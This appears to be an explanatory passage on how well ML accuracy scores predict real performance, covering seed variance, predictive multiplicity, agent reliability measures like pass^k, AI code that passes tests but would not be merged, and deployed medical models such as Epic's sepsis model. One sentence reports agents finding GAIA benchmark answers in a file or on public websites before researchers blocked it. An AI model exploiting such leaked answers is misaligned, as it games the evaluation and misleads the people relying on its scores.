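Withholding the time of day is an obvious remedy, but a network may still depend on it. The rest of the record can be used to predict the time of day with 85% accuracy, partly because certain tests tend to accompany a routine morning sample, so a network could infer the hour. In a preliminary test, a network without the timestamp scored 0.368 on held-out data, slightly better than the 0.346 to 0.366 of the networks that had it. The developers would need to repeat the stress test to find out whether this network still depended on the hour.

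### Accuracy often does carry over

Other experiments make held-out accuracy look like a much better guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, assembled more than 3,000 trained models, from simple methods such as logistic regression to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. In most cases the points lay close to a line. R² is the share of the variation in the new accuracy that the line accounts for:

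| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A new collection made in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
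| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models were usually less accurate on the new data, but by a predictable amount. On the small photographs, models that differed in size, training time or number of training examples all fell on the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on the new data. Where this relationship holds, the model with the best held-out score is also the best model for the new data.

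Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such lines occur. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose examples scatter around the points μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear model with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new data the centres move to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the scatter becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives:

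Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/|θ|.

The first term on the right is a straight line. The second depends on how closely the model's weights line up with Δ. With thousands of inputs, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights, so this term is nearly zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that was 95% accurate falls to about 88%, and one that was 90% accurate falls to about 82%, so their order stays the same.

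The second term also shows how the linear relationship can fail. Two models can have the same held-out accuracy but weights that point in different directions. If the data shift in a direction on which the models differ, rather than a random one, their accuracies on the new data will no longer match. The relationship can also fail when the new data vary in a different pattern from the original data. Adding plain random noise to the small photographs reduced R² to 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

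The exception that matters most for medicine was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. At a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so the random seed was not its only source.

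### How both findings can be true

Miller's team compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour's compared models of nearly the same quality. Suppose that a model's accuracy on new data is the value the line predicts plus a deviation of its own, and that these deviations have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then:

R² = variance of the line's predictions / (variance of the line's predictions + variance of the deviations).

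Suppose the models' scores deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a collection that runs from poor models to excellent ones, the line's predictions might have a standard deviation of 10 points, so R² is 100/101, or 0.99. Among near-equal models, the predictions might have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so R² is 0.01/1.01, or 0.01. If the deviations had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as large as the spread on the pixelated photographs, R² for the varied collection would still be 0.95.

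If accuracy on new data rises linearly with held-out accuracy, a team can therefore expect a model with 90% held-out accuracy to do better on that data than one with 70%, but it learns almost nothing from a difference between 90.0% and 90.1%. Standard scores also varied little among the 100 BERT models, which explains part of the weak correlation, but the models' behaviour still differed just as much.

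Models with higher held-out accuracy can even be less accurate on data that differs from their training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this for models trained to recognise coloured digits whose colour usually matched the right answer, then tested on digits whose colour was a less reliable clue. The reversal appeared when some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted those errors. With correct labels, or with training stopped early, higher held-out accuracy went with higher accuracy on the new digits. The same reversal occurred with satellite images. These experiments did not use medical data, but hospital labels are often wrong and hospital records contain many misleading clues, so the conditions for a reversal could arise there too.

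### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with other networks have found the same pattern as those with BERT and ResNet-50. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system built around a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it six times on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source. On Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst.

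All six runs started from identical parameters, so the differences did not come from random starting values. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left 78% of the variation in the study's main measure of unequal error rates. The order of the training examples probably caused most of it. With an 8-billion-parameter language model and three seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.06 points on held-out data and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence but did not eliminate it.

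The seed also changed how unequally the system performed across groups. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. Resampling the test recordings for a single run, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, gave a range only 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues also enlarged a test of accents almost fourfold. This made the estimate for each model much more precise, but the differences between seeds hardly changed. A team therefore can't use a larger test set for one model to learn how a model trained with another seed would have performed. With only six runs, the size of the spread is a rough estimate.

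Results for language models are more mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 complete training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed a consistent course across seeds, with a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models trained with different seeds disagreed about the next word. Late in training, larger models grew more alike again, while the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry most of the content. Scale may therefore weaken the effect of the seed, but these experiments do not show how much the seed matters in the largest current models. They also compare separate training runs, not repeated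 answers from one finished model.

### Equally good models that disagree about a patient

Two models that are each 90% accurate at a yes-or-no question can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they get different cases wrong. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme with two language models that are both 60% accurate but give the same answer only 20% of the time, the least agreement those scores allow. It also cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, of which 24 used a single fixed seed, so their readers could not see how much the results depended on the seed.

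Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the problem in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 networks in groups of 50, and the networks in each group differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, which used 1,000 of the networks, only two were detectably different in accuracy from the best in their group. This result overstates how equal the networks were, because the method is conservative and the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so networks could differ by up to 16 points there and still count as indistinguishable. A more sensitive test, which looks at the images on which two networks differ, found more differences. For one network design on abdominal scans, only 12.2% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set.

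The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. For half of those ultrasounds, then, some other choice of seed would have changed the answer, though the networks need not have been evenly split. An image counts even if only one network disagrees with the other 49, in which case two networks picked at random would disagree only 4% of the time.

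More accurate models gave more consistent predictions. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed. Lockfisch and colleagues also tried combining up to ten networks, giving a prediction only when all of them agreed and leaving the rest for doctors to review. This usually made predictions more consistent and more accurate, but some patients received no prediction. The method cannot catch mistakes that every network makes, and these remained common on the X-rays.

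*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, which found that disagreement between models is greatest near the boundary between two decisions and disproportionately affects people from minority groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on models that predict whether people will reoffend, notes that a different sample of training data, and not only a different seed, can change an individual's result. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that models with equal scores can also give conflicting explanations, which is a separate issue from whether each explanation is faithful to its own model.

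A hospital can check for disagreement between models by training a small set of them. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set gave nearly the same estimates of disagreement as a set of about 2 million. The small set worked because its models varied in both training data and settings. Fifty models that differ only in their random seed could understate the disagreement.

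### From a failed stress test to a harmed patient

A stress test can show that a model's behaviour depends on something it should not depend on, but not that anyone would be harmed. In the kidney experiment, the researchers simulated a change in hospital routine by editing stored records, and a real hospital might never change so suddenly. A flipped decision could remove either a useful alert or a false one. Even when a useful alert is lost, a nurse may notice the problem anyway, or treatment might have come too late to help even with the alert. The imaging study did not assess the effect on patients either.

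The test itself may also be poor. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared public tests of whether models rely on misleading clues. The best training methods on one test did badly on another, and some tests did not meaningfully measure what they were supposed to. Bell and colleagues advise developers to use the test that most resembles their own problem. A hospital may need to build its own test from its records and planned changes, such as a new laboratory or a different schedule for ward rounds.

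A model that passes a stress test may still be unsafe, because the test covers only the requirement it was designed to check. For example, a model could ignore the time of day and still lead doctors to withhold treatment from the patients who would benefit most. D'Amour and Heller expect teams to revise their stress tests repeatedly as requirements and conditions change, and they suggest external validation as a further check for medical models. To learn whether reliance on the time of day harms patients, researchers would have to follow hospitals that changed their blood-test schedules while using such a model, and compare patient outcomes with those at similar hospitals that kept the old schedule.

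## Language models and agents: average success and repeated success

Language models, which produce text one token at a time, are the most widely used sequence models. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, changing a booking or running code. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A trained network like those that predicted kidney injury normally gives the same output for the same record, so researchers had to train new copies to see different behaviour. But an agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next without being retrained.

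Some of this variation is deliberate, because most language models choose each token partly at random. Developers can often turn the randomness off, but tiny rounding differences remain, which depend partly on how busy the supplier's computers are. One different token early in a task can lead an agent to search a different table, which may change everything it does afterwards.

### Two agents that both score 90%

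Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while a steady agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts every task once, both score about 90%. If each attempts every task eight times, the erratic agent succeeds all eight times on about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), and the steady agent does so on 90%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that tells the two apart. Its pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, the measures are:

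| Measure | Formula for one task | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | p | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8: at least one success in eight | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8: eight successes in eight | p⁸ | 43% | 90% |

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

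pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

For a task with nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs. Nine of those choices leave out the failure, so the estimated probability that eight runs all succeed is 9/45, or 0.2.

The right measure depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep the one that works cares about pass@8. A company whose agent issues refunds cares about pass^k, because every attempt takes effect. The steady agent would also be easier to manage, since the company could learn which requests the agent cannot handle and send them to staff. But retrying never helps, and if the failures all involve one group of customers, the agent will never serve them.

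Real agents are more reliable on some tasks than others, but their results also vary between attempts at the same task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been 2% (0.61⁸) if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded or always failed at a given task.

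### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Repeating the same request shows whether an agent's results are stable, but not whether the agent can handle differently worded requests or broken tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts.

- **Consistency** is the average of three scores, for the agent's outcomes, the steps it takes and the resources it uses. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, which gives the erratic agent 0.64 and the steady one 1.
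- **Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded requests. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.
- **Predictability** is 1 minus the Brier score, using the confidence that the agent reports after each task.
- **Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding too much, with how serious the violations are.

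Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times, with 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

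The conclusion depends partly on the measure of reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the averages for both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability varies less partly because most models already score above 0.9 for robustness, one of its components, and have little room to improve there. The most reliable model falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the shortfall of the least reliable (0.31).

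Outcome consistency also gives the maximum score to an agent that always fails. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50% accuracy has 0.55. If an agent starts to succeed occasionally at tasks it used to fail, its outcome consistency falls, even though it has become more useful. These occasional successes cannot lower its pass^k.

An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the evaluation used only the other 26. The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a consistency of zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are too low. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites, and the researchers blocked this leakage before publishing the final results.

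One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that benchmarks keep getting harder. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, and several later models have come closer to perfect.

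### Results from the second half of 2026

The largest test of repeated success on these newer models comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 office tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user, follows company policy and updates company records. A run passes only if the final records contain every required change and no others. The researchers ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models.

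The last column below divides repeated success by average success. *SEATauBench* (2026) proposes this ratio as a measure of robustness. A perfectly consistent agent would score 1.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
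| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 0.25 |

GPT-5.6-sol has a slightly higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra dependably completes more than twice as many tasks. A company that compared only the averages would probably choose the wrong model for unattended work.

The table also contains the best evidence that reliability can improve along with capability. Average success rose by about a quarter from GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-6 Astra, while repeated success roughly quadrupled. However, GPT-5.6-sol gained more than Astra in average success and much less in repeated success. Even Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt for fewer than half of the tasks.

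The figures for all 20 runs are estimates based on each task's success rate. They are somewhat high, because a task with 19 successes adds (19/20)²⁰, or 0.36, where a strict count would add nothing. However, the simulated user's replies can vary between runs, so some of the inconsistency may not come from the agent.

The newest models are already close to consistent on programming tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks involving Rails, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. Only two of the 60 runs on those 20 tasks failed, so it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. This is a small test of one kind of work, and succeeding three times out of three is much easier than succeeding 20 times out of 20.

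*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, ran 13 agents three times on each task. On each task labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra either succeeded all three times or failed all three times. On tasks labelled "go", GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% of tasks but all three times on only 31%. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents did not succeed all three times on any task. A low pass^k can also mean that an agent cannot do a task at all. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, failed every attempt at the "divert" tasks.

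### Code that passes its tests

An agent's work can also pass every automated check and still not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent's fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that 68%.

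Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automated tests did. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Merging those would add technical debt, which the test score does not measure.

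METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the quality problems. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it looked only at the best models of their time.

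Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one.

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure whether maintainers would accept the code. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode with more than 20 maintainers, who defined what "mergeable" means for their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the 50 hardest tasks. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 53.4%. These later scores are from a revised version with 100 tasks, so the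 difference between them and the earlier scores does not measure progress.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each attempt earns points on a weighted list of criteria, or zero if it fails an essential one, and that the score is the average of five attempts. A score of 54.6% therefore does not mean that maintainers would accept 54.6% of the changes, nor does it show whether an agent produces good code every time.

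### What an agent costs to maintain

Several researchers have extended the idea of technical debt to agents. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "prompt cascades", which resemble the correction cascades in the 2015 paper. A team adds instructions to a prompt one at a time, such as "be polite" or "do not promise refunds", until nobody can edit the prompt safely. The paper also covers supplier updates to the model, which may change an agent's behaviour even if the company using it changes nothing. The hospital had the same problem when its supplier corrected the lactate analyser.

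The paper's real-world example is an insurance company that chained together separate agents for car, home and life policies. Each handover added delay and another place where the process could fail, and changing one step could mean retesting the rest. The example is a single workflow that one of the researchers observed, and the paper gives no figures for the cost.

*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* lists six places where debt can build up: prompts, tools, memory, the links between steps, monitoring and dependence on a supplier. Memory creates a kind of feedback loop without any retraining, because an agent that saves a wrong note about a customer may act on it months later. The paper gives each kind of debt a score d between 0 and 1 and updates it every period:

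new d = (1 − φR) × d + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE.

R is the effort spent on repairs. X is the pressure to make changes, Q is the share of changes that are shortcuts, and G is the quality of the team's controls. V is how much the supplier's platform changes, and E is how exposed the system is to those changes. The Greek letters are weights. Suppose the score is 0.40 and repairs remove a quarter of it, leaving 0.30. If shortcuts then add 0.05 and a supplier's update adds 0.10, the score rises to 0.45, and the team has more debt than before.

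The "stochastic tax" in the title is the recurring work of handling variable results, including checks, retries and human review. Even a team with no debt has to do this work. If the erratic agent processes 100 invoices and each takes two minutes to check, staff must spend 200 minutes looking for about ten mistakes. If staff know which ten invoices the steady agent cannot handle, they can process those themselves and skip the checks.

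These papers offer ways to think about costs but do not measure them. The tax paper illustrates its equations with a simulation of an accounts department. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reinterprets earlier research to work out how 31 known types of AI debt might appear in agents, but it has no cost data. There is some direct evidence about prompts. *PromptDebt* (2025) studied developers' own comments and found that prompts were the most common source of debt specific to language models.

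The reliability tests bear on two of the six kinds of debt. Princeton gives robustness scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when researchers renamed tools' data fields or changed date formats. An ordinary program that looks for "flight_number" would usually fail if the field became "flightNumber", so agents may be easier to maintain in this respect. Most models did worse when researchers reworded the request, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. All these changes kept the original meaning, so the tests do not show what an agent would do if a tool began to return different values under the same name, as the lactate analyser did.

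Li and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and tools, so their results show how much a change of model can matter to a team that depends on a supplier. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-6 Astra would have raised average success slightly on the consulting tasks, from 54.6% to 56.8%, but cut it from 62.7% to 46.6% on car insurance. The results don't show how often suppliers' routine updates cause such losses. A team can check for them by running its own tasks several times before and after an update. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests for this kind of comparison, which can identify individual tasks that have become less reliable even when the average has improved.

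## What happened when accurate models were put into use

In the kidney-injury experiment, D'Amour and colleagues edited stored records, so the predictions didn't affect anyone's care. Several other medical models have been in daily use long enough for researchers to compare the developer's score with what happened on wards and in clinics. Some did much worse than their scores suggested, while others seem to have helped patients.

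### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

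In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh objected that this definition was not the one that matters to patients, but did not think Epic had calculated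 its figure wrongly.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But the threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment might have helped them, but the model flagged 38 hospital stays for every one of these patients.

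Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could warn doctors of anything they did not already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the results three times, each time counting fewer of the model's predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
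|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture were treated as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

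Part of the decline occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a basic model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only the earlier predictions. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so its dependence on doctors' behaviour probably explains some, but not all, of the loss.

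The first version also did badly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments it identified 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and people with several illnesses.

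*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result from a small randomised trial. The researchers assigned 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department either to usual care or to usual care plus an alert from Epic's model, which also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist, but it suggests that a hospital can get some benefit from a model with a poor AUC if the right person receives the alert and acts on it.

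### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also replaced the billing-code definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both suspected infection and signs of organ damage. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

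This time the model performed about as well as its developer had reported. Epic gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained the model and put it into use. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version, which ran hidden in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90.

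The same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against relying on a score from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total. However, an alert could hardly have given doctors much warning of sepsis that was present within an hour of arrival.

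The live alerts may have affected the results, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can cause a patient to be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the systems switched to the new model, which suggests this effect was small. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

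A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the scores, avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one on a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and reported the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. For the same model and the same 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 under one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis.

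The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits in Dutta's study ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and those without it are usually easy to rank below a patient who has it, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, so a hospital that wants alerts for its wards would be wrong to expect 0.89. The AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but not when they used antibiotic or blood-culture orders as the cut-off.

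Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the AUC also depends on how researchers evaluate a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. They silently tested a copy of the model that had not been trained on local data, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The usual method gives each patient one score, which here was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, but nobody on a ward can use it because it depends on knowing when sepsis will begin.

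Tuttle and colleagues then assessed each hour of a stay separately, starting two hours after admission. They used the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the usual method. They also imitated a common hospital practice by muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, which meant an early false alert could block a later true one. With muting, the AUC fell to 0.53.

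Other researchers have found a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they judged individual predictions over the next eight hours. Local training probably accounts for some of the difference from 0.62. Tuttle's method may also contribute, because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival doesn't raise the model's AUC.

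### A cost prediction used as a measure of need

Many US health systems used the commercial algorithm mentioned earlier to find patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

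The algorithm predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

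Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally ill patients had the same chance of selection, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those automatically enrolled instead of 17.7%. They also trained new models on the same kind of records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

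Testing on held-out cost data could not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, which the algorithm was not designed to predict. Their study shows which patients missed out on extra help, but not how much that help would have improved their health.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine every patient with diabetes, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away for grading. Patients may wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google developed a system that grades a photograph within minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the system on 25,326 stored photographs from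 Thailand's national screening programme. The system identified 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for the programme's graders, and correctly ruled out 96% of the cases that did not (its specificity).

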